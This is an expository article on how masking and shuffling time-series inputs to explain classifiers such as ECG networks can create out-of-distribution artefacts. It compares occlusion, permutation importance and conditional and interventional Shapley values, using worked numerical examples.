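# Out-of-distribution artefacts when time series and signals are masked or shuffled to explain a model

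## Masking and shuffling signals to explain a model

A signal, or time series, is a list of measurements in time order, such as the voltage between electrodes on a chest, the sound pressure at a microphone, or the vibration of a bearing. *Explainable AI for Time Series Classification* (Theissler, Spinnato and colleagues, 2022) defines it as an ordered set of observations with one or more dimensions, and calls the parallel series in a many-dimensional signal its channels. A classifier is a function that maps a signal to a probability for each of several classes. Many accurate classifiers are neural networks, and people can't tell why a network made a prediction by reading its weights.

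To estimate how much part of a signal matters to a model, researchers alter that part, run the model again and measure the change in its output. Masking overwrites the part with a replacement value such as zero, while shuffling replaces it with real values from another recording or another time. The procedure needs no access to the inside of the model and is easy to explain to a cardiologist. However, the altered signal may resemble nothing in the training data. This can produce an artefact, which is a change in output caused by the strangeness of the input, whatever the missing part contained.

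### A classifier of single heartbeats

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity. A normal beat always has the same parts in the same order. The P wave, a small bump, comes first. The QRS complex, a tall, narrow spike with the R peak at its top, comes next, followed by the T wave, a broader bump. The PR interval runs from the start of the P wave to the start of the spike, and the ST segment is the nearly flat stretch between the spike and the T wave.

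Kachuee, Fazeli and Sarrafzadeh (2018), in *ECG Heartbeat Classification*, trained a convolutional network to sort single heartbeats into five categories, including normal beats and premature beats that start in the ventricles. They used one channel (lead II, one of the twelve standard views of the heart) at 125 readings per second. They rescaled each ten-second window to run from zero to one, cut out each beat as a segment 1.2 times as long as the typical gap between R peaks, and padded it with zeros to a fixed length. On 4,079 beats held out from training, the network averaged 93.4% accuracy.

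An attribution method takes such a network and one beat, and returns a score for every time point, usually drawn as colours along the trace. Different methods score the same beat very differently. In *Beyond Local Inspection*, Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026) applied thirteen methods to ECG networks. One of the networks detected ischemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle that clinicians look for in the ST segment. One version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network's layers, put 4.6% of its relevance on the ST segment. Another version put 63.8% there, and random scores put 38.1% there.

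The variant agrees better with clinical guidelines, but this cannot show which of the two better describes the network, because a network can reach the right diagnosis from the wrong part of the beat. Gumpfer and colleagues state that they measured agreement with the guidelines, not faithfulness, which is how well the scores match what the network relied on. Measuring faithfulness requires altering the input.

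### The occlusion score and the permutation score

The simplest interference is occlusion. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) credits it to Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, who slid a patch across images and recorded the prediction at each position. For a signal x, a segment S and a model output f, the score is

occlusion score of S = f(x) − f(x with S replaced)

Suppose the heartbeat network gives a beat a 0.92 probability of being ventricular, and this falls to 0.40 when we replace the QRS complex with a flat line. The complex's score is the difference, 0.52. Sliding the flat line along the beat gives a score for every position.

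The permutation score comes from the statistician Leo Breiman, who introduced it in 2001 for random forests, a kind of model that averages many decision trees. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, write it as a rise in loss, where the loss L is a penalty for a wrong prediction. One shuffles feature j across all the examples, leaves everything else in place, and computes

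permutation score of j = sum over examples i of [ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ with j shuffled)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) ]

with yᵢ the true answer for example i. Sood and Craven (2021), in *Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models*, carried this over to signals. They replace a window of one channel in one recording with the same window from another recording, measure the change in loss, and average over many donor recordings and then over all the recordings in the test set. They move whole windows because shuffling time steps one by one would ignore the correlations within a series.

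Occlusion is local, in the terms of Theissler and colleagues, because it concerns one prediction. It needs no true label. The permutation score is global and does need labels. It also measures only how much a channel improves the predictions. A channel that changes the output without improving the predictions gets a score near zero, since shuffling it does not raise the loss on average.

In this literature, "shuffling" can mean at least three operations. The first, used in the permutation score, replaces values with those from other recordings. Replacing the whole channel of a single-lead heartbeat this way is not very informative, because the network receives another patient's intact, natural beat with the wrong label. Putting one patient's ST segment into another patient's beat is more informative, because it breaks the link between the segment and its surroundings but keeps the segment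 itself in order.

Sood and Craven also scramble the values inside a window of a single recording to find out whether the model depends on their order. This keeps every voltage but destroys the shape of the trace. Reversing a segment, which Schlegel, Arnout and colleagues (2019) call a swap in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of XAI Methods on Time Series*, is gentler. Each reading inside the segment keeps its neighbours, so the trace stays smooth except perhaps at the two ends, but a slow rise followed by a fast fall becomes a fast rise followed by a slow fall.

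### Making an explanation and testing one

Researchers use these operations to make explanations, as above, and also to test them, including explanations from methods that never alter the signal, such as gradient-based ones. The test assumes that if a method has found the points that matter, overwriting them should hurt the model's performance more than overwriting others. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, point out that both uses depend on every arbitrary choice in the removal step. In their image tests, which of three attribution methods performed best changed with the replacement and with the order of removal.

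An artefact can therefore enter when someone computes the scores, when someone checks them, or at both stages. Errors at both stages are especially awkward because they can agree. An occlusion method that replaces parts of the signal with zeros will give high scores to places where a run of zeros disrupts the network's output, and a test that also fills with zeros will then confirm that those places are sensitive.

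*Time to Focus* (Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) altered signals both to explain a model and to test the explanations. It compared twelve attribution methods, including occlusion and permutation, and tested all of them by setting points to zero or restoring them from zero. On ECG5000, a set of heartbeats with 140 time steps and five classes, feature ablation (which removes points one at a time) needed only the top 6% of points to recover 90% of the network's original predictions. The gradient-based methods needed between 11% and 32%. Some of that lead may come from feature ablation's similarity to the test. On a set of hand gestures, however, feature ablation needed 26% of the points, while Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based method, needed 12%.

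### The perturbation curve

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) set out the usual form of the test, for photographs, in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. They overwrote the locations in an image with random values, from the highest score to the lowest, and recorded the model's output after every step. This order is called most-relevant-first, and least-relevant-first is the reverse. The perturbation curve plots the output against the share of the input altered so far. They summarised each curve by its average fall from the starting output, which is larger when the curve drops early.

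Suppose a model takes a signal of five points, and its output is 0.05 plus a fixed contribution from each intact point. Points 1 to 5 contribute 0.04, 0.10, 0.45, 0.25 and 0.06, so the output for the untouched signal is 0.95. A perfect attribution method ranks point 3 first, then 4, 2, 5 and 1.

| Points altered | Output, most relevant first | Output, least relevant first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
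| 1 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Both curves must end at 0.05 because no original points remain by then. Averaged over the six rows, the output falls by 0.62 in the first order and by 0.28 in the second. The difference, 0.34, is the simplest form of the degradation score. A poor method that ranked the points 2, 5, 3, 1, 4 would produce a most-relevant-first curve that starts 0.95, 0.85, 0.79 and has an average fall of only 0.40.

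A fast drop in the most-relevant-first order is supposed to show that the model used the high-scoring points, and a slow drop in the least-relevant-first order is supposed to show that it did not need the low-scoring ones. Both orders are still commonly used on signals. *ShapeX* (2025) reports least-relevant-first results on 112 datasets and treats a slow, smooth decline as evidence that an explanation is reliable. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) applies both orders, one step at a time, to artificial series of 150 steps.

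*A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI* (Schlegel and Keim, 2023) traces the use of this test on time series to a 2019 study by Schlegel and colleagues. They ran five attribution methods on ten datasets, including heartbeats from the MIT-BIH collection that Kachuee and colleagues also used. They altered the points with attribution scores above a single threshold, for instance the top tenth, and measured the accuracy once instead of drawing a full curve. Besides reversing segments, they set points to zero, inverted them (replaced each value with the maximum minus the value) or replaced a segment with its own mean. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of random points.

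For a small convolutional network, zeroing the points picked by the method DeepLIFT reduced accuracy more than zeroing random points, as hoped. The losses were 0.48 and 0.17 on the normalised scale used by Schlegel and colleagues. Inverting random points, however, gave a loss of 0.45, the same as inverting the points picked by DeepLIFT or by saliency maps, and more than inverting those picked by two of the other three methods. They concluded that attribution methods built for images and text do work on time series. But the inversion results are also consistent with the damage coming mostly from the inverted values and hardly at all from the choice of points. Schlegel and colleagues did warn that a zero can itself indicate an anomaly in a time series.

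### What counts as out of distribution for a signal

*Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) strictly defines an input as out of distribution if the process behind the normal data cannot generate it, so that its probability density is zero. Because sensors are noisy and few signals are strictly impossible, in practice the term has to cover inputs that the process would rarely or never produce. That process is the one behind the training data, and *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) likewise states that a model's training set defines what is out of distribution for it. For example, a healthy child's heartbeat may be out of distribution if the training set contained only adult heartbeats.

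*Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) measures the distribution shift caused by altering signals. It estimates the probability density of the original signals and counts altered signals as out of distribution when their density under that estimate is low. The paper calls the shift a "critical vulnerability" of perturbation-based attribution.

One cannot spot out-of-distribution artefacts in a signal by checking its values one at a time. Anomaly detection researchers have long had names for such cases. *MSAD* (2025) explains that a contextual anomaly lies within the normal range and is abnormal only given the points around it. For example, a reading of 0.9 is ordinary at the R peak of a heartbeat but very odd in the middle of the ST segment. In a collective anomaly, according to *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in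 Multivariate Time Series* (2025), each time stamp often looks normal but the sequence as a whole does not. A scrambled QRS complex, for instance, contains only genuine voltages, but no heart produces them in that order.

Masking or shuffling part of a signal can push it out of distribution because the parts depend on one another. At 125 readings per second, neighbouring readings are 8 milliseconds apart, and each one nearly determines the next. Channels also constrain each other, sometimes exactly. In a standard ECG, the voltage in lead II equals the sum of leads I and III at every instant, so replacing lead I with another patient's breaks a relation that held in every training example. Less obviously, a flat patch with hard edges adds frequencies that a recorder's filters normally remove, because it puts two sudden steps into the trace and a step spreads energy over the whole spectrum.

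Whether zero is a neutral value for masking depends on how the data were prepared. Mercier and colleagues standardised their signals, so zero was the mean. For the network of Kachuee and colleagues, zero is the lowest reading in the ten-second window, so masking the QRS complex with zeros replaces the tallest peak with the lowest value. Their beats are also padded with zeros. The shorter beats of a fast heart get more padding, so a long run of zeros at the end of the input is itself a sign of a fast heart. Masking the last part of a beat with zeros therefore adds a false sign of a fast heart instead of removing information.

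### Lost information or a strange input

A drop in the output after masking thus does not by itself show whether the removed features were informative or the masked inputs came from a different distribution. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) made this point about drops in performance on images when the model is not retrained. It proposed remove-and-retrain, which trains a new model on the altered data.

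Suppose that altering any one point in the five-point signal adds a penalty of 0.30 to its occlusion score purely because the gap looks odd. Point 1, which contributes 0.04, then scores 0.34, and point 3, which contributes 0.45, scores 0.75. The scores are wrong, but the ranking is still correct because the penalty is the same everywhere. There is no reason to expect real penalties to be equal. If the penalty is 0.50 at point 1 and zero at point 3, point 1 scores 0.54 and ranks first, even though it is the least important point in the signal.

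*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) found signs of such a penalty in image classifiers. At the start of the perturbation curve, masking random pixels lowered the output quite fast compared with masking the pixels that attribution methods had ranked highest. Scattered random pixels carry little information about what is in a photograph, so the drop more likely came from the unusual appearance of isolated dots. Shuffling can also create unrealistic inputs. Hooker and Mentch note that if a model includes gender, permuting pregnancy status means evaluating the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) call scores from unrestricted shuffling flawed for this reason.

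An unnatural input does not always produce an artefact, however. Blücher and colleagues compared two image networks with the same architecture but different training by covering parts of the images with patches of the average colour. The patched images were equally unnatural for both networks, but the standard network quickly lost confidence in the original class, while the other still predicted the correct class confidently even when the patches hid much of the image. They attribute the second network's confidence to the elaborate alterations made to the images during its training.

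## What shuffling does to correlated measurements

Unlike masking with zeros, shuffling takes every replacement value from a real recording, but that value can still fit its new surroundings badly. The size of the mismatch depends on how strongly nearby readings are correlated, and we can calculate it exactly for a simple kind of signal.

### One swapped point

In a first-order autoregressive signal, each reading equals a fixed fraction φ of the previous reading plus fresh Gaussian noise. Take φ = 0.95 and scale the noise so that the readings have mean zero and variance one. Adjacent readings then have a correlation of 0.95. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, so for adjacent readings

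variance of the step = 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.95 = 0.10, standard deviation 0.32

Now swap the reading at one time for the reading at the same time in another recording. The donor reading is independent of its new neighbours, so the covariance is zero:

variance of the step = 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, standard deviation 1.41

The step is now about four and a half times its usual size. The mismatch is worse if we look at both neighbours together. Given the readings on either side, the best guess for the one between them is

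best guess = φ / (1 + φ²) × (left + right) = 0.499 × (left + right)

which is almost exactly their average. The true reading scatters around this guess with

variance = (1 − φ²) / (1 + φ²) = 0.0975 / 1.9025 = 0.051, standard deviation 0.23

The donor reading has variance 1 and is unrelated to the guess, which has variance 1 − 0.051 = 0.949. The gap between them therefore has variance 1.949 and standard deviation 1.40, about six times the 0.23 for a true reading. A true reading lies within 0.46 of the guess, or two of its standard deviations, 95% of the time, while a donor reading lies that close only about a quarter of the time.

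Suppose a model has to predict the slope between two adjacent readings and computes it exactly, so its error is zero. (Convolutional networks often contain filters that do roughly this.) Shuffling the later reading across signals raises the mean squared error to 2. The slope has a variance of only 0.10, so a model that always predicted zero would have an error of 0.10. The permutation score of a single reading is therefore twenty times the error from ignoring the whole signal.

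### The extrapolation argument

In the slope example, we know the model's formula, and it holds everywhere. Trained models have a further problem, which Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019) discuss in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, an expanded version of the paper by Hooker and Mentch. If two features are strongly and positively correlated, no training example pairs a high value of one with a low value of the other. Shuffling one of them creates many such pairs. The training data don't constrain the model's predictions for these pairs, so the predictions depend on how the learning method extrapolates, and they affect the permutation score.

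Hooker and colleagues argue that a large bias of this kind requires both correlated features and a flexible model. Their first theorem shows what happens without the flexibility. Take a linear model fitted by least squares, with coefficient β for feature j and squared error as the loss. Write r for the model's error on an example before shuffling. Shuffling changes the error to r + β(x − x′), where x is the old value and x′ the new one, so the loss rises by

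β²(x − x′)² + 2rβ(x − x′)

Least squares makes the errors sum to zero and leaves them uncorrelated with every feature, so the second term vanishes on average over the shuffles. What remains is

expected permutation score of j = 2β² × sum over examples of (x − mean of x)²

The correlation between features does not appear anywhere. A fitted plane continues outside the data and is correct there if it is correct within the data.

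Each tree in a random forest divides the space of features into boxes and predicts the average training answer in each box, so the forest does not continue its pattern in this way. Hooker and colleagues illustrate this with an answer that equals x₁ plus a little noise, and a second feature, x₂, that has no effect but has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. They trained forests on 200 points and repeated this 100 times. A shuffled point with a high x₁ and a low x₂ has few training points nearby, so the box around it extends to more distant ones. In some trees, these are points where both features are high. In others, both are low, and the tree predicts a low answer even though x₁ is high. Where training points are scarce, the average prediction therefore varies with x₂, and x₂ receives importance that it does not have.

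Neural networks failed in a different way. Across 100 networks trained on the same kind of data, predictions varied much more away from the training points than near them. These erratic predictions raise the squared error, which makes a shuffled feature look important.

Their main simulation used ten features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first five had a coefficient of 1, the sixth had 0, and the others had 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. The noise had a standard deviation of only 0.1. They fitted forests, networks with 20 hidden units and linear models to 2,000 examples, and averaged the importance rankings over 50 simulations. When the features were independent, the rankings were correct for all three kinds of model. When the first two features had a correlation of 0.9, forests and networks ranked them above the other three features with a coefficient of 1, and often above the feature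 with a coefficient of 1.2. The rankings from the linear models were still correct.

In a second set of simulations, Hooker and colleagues lowered the coefficients of the two correlated features to 0.8, so that their correct average rank was 4, counting up from the least important. Larger samples brought their average rank down to 4 when the correlation was weak. When it was strong, the average rank fell as the sample grew from 100 to 5,000 but never went below 5.

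The result for networks seems to depend on how well the network extrapolates. Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the main simulation in different software, with networks that explained 99% of the variance in new data. Only the forest, which explained 85%, inflated the scores of the correlated pair. The networks' scores stayed close to those for independent features.

### Conditional replacement and relearning

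One remedy is conditional permutation, which replaces a feature's value with one drawn from its distribution given all the other features. Other remedies train a new model without the feature, with the feature shuffled in the training data ("permute-and-relearn"), or with the feature replaced by conditional draws. All of these need at least one more model, to predict either the answer or the feature itself.

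A second theorem of Hooker and colleagues shows that with squared error all four remedies aim at the same quantity, up to a constant factor. This is how much worse the best possible prediction becomes when the feature is lost and the others may stand in for it. For a linear model, the expected score under conditional permutation is

2β² × sum over examples of the variance of x given the other features

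This score differs from the unrestricted one only in using the conditional variance instead of the ordinary variance, but that can change the ranking a great deal. Borgonovo and colleagues calculated the true values for the ten-feature simulation. When the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9, the score of each correlated feature falls from 0.167 to 0.033. The feature with coefficient 0.5 has a score of 0.044, so it ranks above the correlated features even though their coefficients are twice as large.

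Scores fall more steeply in signals. In the autoregressive example, the conditional variance of a reading is 0.051, so for a linear model, conditional permutation gives every reading about a twentieth of its unrestricted score, whatever the coefficients. Leads I, II and III of an ECG are an extreme case, because any one of them follows exactly from the other two and so has a conditional variance of zero. Even if a network read only lead II, conditional permutation would give that lead a score of zero. A low conditional score means that the rest of the input could replace the feature, but the model may still rely on it.

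Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this "compensation effect" and say the most reliable check they know of is to remove or permute pairs of features together and then retrain. They also warn against using permute-and-relearn as a significance test. They added noise features that had a correlation of 0.7 with real ones but added no information about the answer. In a test at the 5% level, these features should have come out as significant about 5% of the time. The rate was far higher in many settings when the substitute values were shuffled, especially as the number of noise features grew, but stayed near 5% when they were drawn from the true conditional distribution. Hooker and colleagues therefore regard conditional replacement combined with relearning as close to a gold standard.

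The choice of measure also matters on real data. In a random forest that predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features, temperature was important by the usual permutation score but quite unimportant when the model was retrained after permuting it. Someone who selected features by the usual score might have kept temperature and discarded the year.

### Restricted permutation

Conditional permutation requires the distribution of one feature given all the others, which is rarely known. One shortcut is to predict the feature from the others by regression, shuffle the residuals (the actual values minus the predicted ones) between examples, and add them back to the predictions. Borgonovo and colleagues show that this can still produce impossible values. When two features ranged from 0 to 1 and had a correlation of 0.95, some of the new points fell outside that range.

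Their quantile-based strategy does the same thing after converting each value to its rank within that feature and the rank to the matching value of a standard normal distribution. It runs the regression, shuffles the residuals, adds them back and converts the results to the original units. No value can leave the observed range, because the procedure only moves values to other quantiles of the same feature. Their other main strategy uses the same conversion but replaces the regression with knockoffs, which are artificial features built to have the same correlations as the real ones.

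Both strategies provably produce new data that follow the intended distribution if a Gaussian copula describes the features, meaning that all the dependence between features comes down to ordinary correlations once each feature is on the normal scale. The autoregressive signal meets this condition exactly, so the regression gives the best guess from the two neighbours. The shuffled residuals have a standard deviation of 0.23. Heartbeats probably don't meet the condition, because the R peak arrives slightly earlier in some beats than in others. A given time step may therefore fall on the peak or beside it, and a single table of correlations describes this variation poorly.

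In the ten-feature simulation, quantile-based scores for the linear model and the network nearly matched the true values, and the knockoff scores were also close. The forest's scores varied more. The differences were much larger on a dataset of 506 Boston housing records. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression that included products of pairs of features and explained 92% of the variance in the test data. Ordinary shuffling gave the share of land zoned for large plots a score of about 220. The house prices have a variance of only about 84, so shuffling this one feature made the model far worse than always guessing the average price. The score fell to 0.72 with quantile-based permutation but only to 54 with knockoffs. The true value is unknown here, so the gap between the two restricted scores is a reason for caution.

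The random forest was the least affected of the three models on the housing data but the most affected in the ten-feature simulation, so the type of model alone is not enough to predict how bad the artefacts will be. The housing result is consistent with how the models extrapolate. A forest can only return averages of the target values in its training data, which limits its errors. A product of two features has no such limit when shuffling pairs values that never occur together.

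### Points, windows and channels

With signals, an easier way to reduce the damage is to move whole windows, as Sood and Craven do in their method, TIME. Suppose we replace 21 consecutive readings of the autoregressive signal. Taking each from a different recording creates 22 joins between unrelated readings, while taking all 21 as one window from the same recording creates only two. Those two joins are as rough as before, with a typical step of 1.41, but the middle of the block fits in much better. Given the nearest original readings, which are 11 steps away, the middle reading has a standard deviation of 0.71. A donor value there misses the best guess by about 1.7 of these standard deviations instead of six.

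Different kinds of shuffling break different dependences:

| Operation | Order and shape inside the window | Joins at its edges | Relation to other channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace each point from a different recording | Lost | Broken | Broken |
| Replace a window of one channel from one recording | Kept | Broken | Broken |
| Replace the same window in all channels from one recording | Kept | Broken | Kept within the window |
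| Replace one whole channel | Kept | None | Broken |
| Scramble the values within a window | Lost, though the values remain | Broken | Broken |
| Draw the window from its true conditional distribution | Natural | Natural | Natural |

The position of the edges matters as well. Sood and Craven prove a formula for models that add up separate contributions from inside and outside the window, when the channels are independent and the loss is squared error:

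expected score = 2 × [covariance of the answer with the inside part − covariance of the inside part with the outside part]

In the slope model, a window that contains both readings leaves no outside part, so the score is 2 × 0.10 = 0.20. This is reasonable, since the swap replaces one genuine slope with another. If the edge falls between the readings, the inside part is the later reading and the outside part is minus the earlier one. Their covariance is −0.95, so the score is 2 × (0.05 + 0.95) = 2, ten times as high after moving the edge by one time step.

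This effect can help TIME locate the important window in a channel. TIME searches for the longest stretches at the beginning and end of the channel that it can shuffle with almost no rise in loss, and keeps what lies between them. Sood and Craven expect a trial stretch that cuts into the important window to have an inflated score, because it separates correlated readings. The search then shortens the stretch, as it should. However, the inflation is a problem when comparing the sizes of scores. TIME also uses permutation tests to test which channels, windows and orderings matter, with a limit on the expected share of false discoveries.

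On artificial data with ten channels of 20 time steps, TIME found 92% of the relevant time steps, and 5% of those it reported were false. Shuffling single time steps found 82%, with 18% false, and setting them to zero found 67%, with 33% false. But these results are not good evidence that windows reduce artefacts from extrapolation, because the models were formulas with some noise terms added. They weren't trained, so they couldn't become unreliable on inputs unlike their training data. Each relevant channel also had exactly one important window, as TIME assumes.

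Sood and Craven also applied TIME to a recurrent network that predicts deaths in intensive care from 76 channels covering 48 hours. TIME picked out 31 channels, nearly always in the more recent hours. A network retrained on only those windows scored 0.835 on a standard measure of discrimination, against 0.838 for the original and 0.801 on average for random choices. Some of the channels are flags that mark which values of another channel were interpolated. Shuffling a measurement without its flag can therefore leave an interpolated stretch marked as measured, even if the stretch itself is intact.

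The TIME paper acknowledges that its method may create out-of-distribution inputs and inflate the scores of correlated features. It suggests shuffling groups of correlated channels together, which TIME supports, or using conditional permutation. However, it notes that accurate conditional distributions for signals are hard to estimate.

### Is behaviour on impossible inputs still behaviour?

One could reply that a model is a function, and that its output on an impossible input is as much a fact about it as its output on any other. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a careful version of this view for Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides a model's output among its features. One reveals the features one at a time, records how the expected output changes with each, and averages over all possible orders. Computing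 the expected output requires filling in the features not yet revealed. Interventional Shapley values fill them in from random examples, as unrestricted shuffling does, while conditional Shapley values use values that are plausible given the revealed features.

Janzing and colleagues consider a model that returns its first input and ignores its second. The two inputs are always equal, and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. Suppose both are 1. The expected output is 0.5 before either input is revealed and 1 after both are, leaving 0.5 to divide between them. The interventional method gives all of it to the first input. Under the conditional method, revealing the second input also reveals the first, so the expected output rises to 1 whichever is revealed first. Each input therefore gets 0.25, even though the model ignores the second.

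They explain this in causal terms. A program's inputs cause its output, whatever causes what in the patient, and one can set each input separately. The program can therefore take a heartbeat with another person's ST segment as input, even though no heart could produce it. This view seems right but incomplete. It is also the relevant one if the model will receive such inputs in use, for example when an electrode comes loose and one channel of a multichannel recording goes wrong while the others continue. Hooker and colleagues' complaint about bias concerns people who want to learn about the process being modelled. They themselves exclude the "model audit", in which one takes the fitted model as given and only wants to summarise it.

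True statements about a model's behaviour on spliced inputs can add up to a false explanation of its behaviour on a real input. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) constructed an example in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. They generated 10,000 data points with 20 features. In 99% of the points, all the features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the remaining 1%, the first five features followed the opposite value, which made these points outliers. An isolation forest, a standard outlier detector, classified every point correctly. A correct explanation of an outlier should therefore give the first five features the five largest scores.

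Interventional values got this wrong for a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional values had a far lower error rate throughout. Frye and colleagues traced the errors to the splicing, which creates new outliers by mixing readings of 0 with readings of 1. The detector correctly flagged these mixtures, but it did so because of features that the splicing had corrupted, and the method wrongly attributed the alarms to the features of the original point.

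They also object that models that are indistinguishable on real data can behave completely differently off it. For example, one ECG model could read lead II while another adds leads I and III. The two give identical outputs on every genuine recording. Interventional values attribute the output to lead II in the first model and to leads I and III in the second, whereas conditional values are the same for both. Frye and colleagues retrained an income model on census data with a penalty for depending on sex. The new model made the same predictions as the old one for 98.5% of the people, yet its interventional value for sex was zero. The conditional values remained similar. An auditor who used interventional values to look for bias would have cleared the new model, even though its predictions had barely changed.

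Extreme outputs can also dominate the average. In the Boston regression, Borgonovo and colleagues examined a house with a market value of 8.8 and a predicted value of 6.0. SHAP, the most widely used software for Shapley values, assigned the property tax rate an attribution of 448. Some of the spliced inputs used to compute that number had predicted prices around −1,000. The model did produce these outputs, but they explain very little about its prediction of 6.0.

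The reply therefore holds if we are asking what the program would do if someone changed this input alone. But most people want a heatmap over a heartbeat to show which parts of a natural signal led to the prediction, and the reply doesn't hold for that question unless the model responds to the altered signal much as it responds to natural variation. A linear model may do so, but we can't assume that a neural network does.

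### Describing the model or describing the data

Conditional values can give credit to an input that the model does not use, as in the example of Janzing and colleagues. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) proposes choosing between interventional and conditional values according to the purpose. It calls interventional values "true to the model" because they give no credit to unused features, and conditional values "true to the data" because they spread credit over all features that carry the same information. In a linear model of mortality fitted to data from 25,535 people, with body mass index left out, the index still received conditional credit because it was correlated with waist size and the other features.

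They tested the proposal in two settings, the first of which was a model of loan defaults. Starting with the features ranked highest for each applicant, they set one feature after another to its average and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much further with interventional rankings. This result was almost guaranteed, because the test changes one input at a time and ignores correlations, just as interventional values do. It shows that interventional values are good at identifying which inputs affect the model's output when changed in this way.

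In the second setting, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from each correlated group and discard the rest. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional values did. However, a model that spreads its coefficients over correlated genes did about as well with interventional values. That model took seconds to fit, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

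Others reject the choice between interventional and conditional values. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, accept that interventional values are sensitive to irrelevant model behaviour outside the data, but find that conditional values depend too heavily on the data distribution and can mislead. They keep the intervention but evaluate the model only at inputs that resemble real data. Two of the three had argued for interventional values with Janzing four years earlier. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes values that depend on why the features are correlated. In its linear example, these equal the interventional values if two features share a common cause, and the conditional values if each influences the other. The leads of an ECG share a common cause in the heart, which would favour interventional values for them, even though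 these require evaluating the model on impossible combinations of lead readings.

When features are independent, the two kinds of value are equal and the dispute disappears. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest rewriting a model's inputs in terms of independent factors. This is easy for the autoregressive signal, because the noise terms that generate it are independent of one another. Replacing one noise term with the one from another recording changes the reading at that moment and, by a shrinking amount, all later readings. The resulting signal is still natural, but the score now describes a disturbance and its after-effects rather than a single reading. Nobody can write down such factors by hand for a heartbeat, so they would have to be learned from recordings.

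## How masking mixes lost information with artefacts

Shuffling moves real values to the wrong positions, whereas masking usually replaces them with values that nobody measured, such as zeros or averages. An occlusion score therefore reflects both the loss of the old values and the effect of the new ones. If a detector is simple enough that we know what it responds to, we can separate these two effects exactly.

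### A false score from a fault detector

Suppose a detector reports a fault whenever two adjacent readings differ by more than 1. A signal of 100 readings is flat at 2, so the detector reports no fault. Replacing readings 30 to 39 with zeros makes the signal drop from 2 to 0 and later jump back, so the detector reports a fault. If the output is 1 for "no fault" and 0 for "fault", this stretch has an occlusion score of 1, the highest possible. Every other stretch gets the same score, however short it is, although the original signal is flat throughout. Linear interpolation, which draws a straight line between the readings on either side of the gap, fills the gap with 2s instead, so the output stays the same and the score is zero.

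Masking with zeros can also hide the part of the signal that matters. Suppose the signal has a real fault, a step from 2 to 3.5 between readings 50 and 51. Setting any stretch to zero, even one that covers the step, leaves at least one jump larger than 1, so the detector still reports a fault and every score is zero. Interpolating reading 50 alone gives 2.75, halfway between its neighbours. This splits the step into two jumps of 0.75, and the detector no longer reports a fault. Interpolating reading 51 alone has the same effect, and no other reading does, so interpolation locates the step exactly.

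Interpolation would fail to remove the information that a detector of slow drift uses. Filling a masked gap in a steady rise with a straight line reproduces the rise, so no single stretch in the middle would seem to matter. We can't call a replacement neutral without knowing what the model responds to.

### How a replacement misleads

In the fault detector, the edges of the mask cause the artefacts. *Dealing with missing data* (2015) describes how such edges affect a signal's frequencies, for gaps in recordings from the MICROSCOPE space mission. It explains that a signal with gaps equals the full signal multiplied by a mask that is 1 where readings survive and 0 elsewhere. Multiplication in time is convolution in frequency, so each frequency in the signal leaks into those around it in a pattern that depends on the shape of the mask. A single gap spreads each frequency over a band whose width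 depends on the length of the gap, while regularly spaced gaps create false peaks.

For example, if we overwrite 100 readings with zeros in a flat signal of 500 readings sampled at 125 Hz, the total energy of the change is the same wherever the zeros go. If the zeros form one block, about 90% of that energy lies below 1.25 Hz. If we place them at random, about a fifth of the energy is a constant offset, and the rest spreads almost evenly up to 62.5 Hz, the highest frequency this sampling rate can represent. A network with filters for sharp features will therefore respond much more to the scattered zeros than to the block.

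These extra frequencies are harmless in some uses. *Solving nonlinear subsonic compressible flow in infinite domain via multi-stage neural networks* (2026) fills a region outside the physical domain with zeros. The jump at the region's boundary creates high-frequency artefacts, but they can usually be ignored because the aim is to find the dominant frequency. When a masked signal is given to a classifier, similar artefacts may still affect its output.

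A mask at the end of a recording can create a second edge if the model begins with a Fourier transform, which treats the recording as one period of a repeating signal and so places the last reading next to the first. *DropoutTS* (2026), a paper on forecasting, warns that a large difference between those two readings spreads high-frequency artefacts across the spectrum, and removes a linear trend from each series before the transform. Masking the end with zeros can create such a difference in a series that had none.

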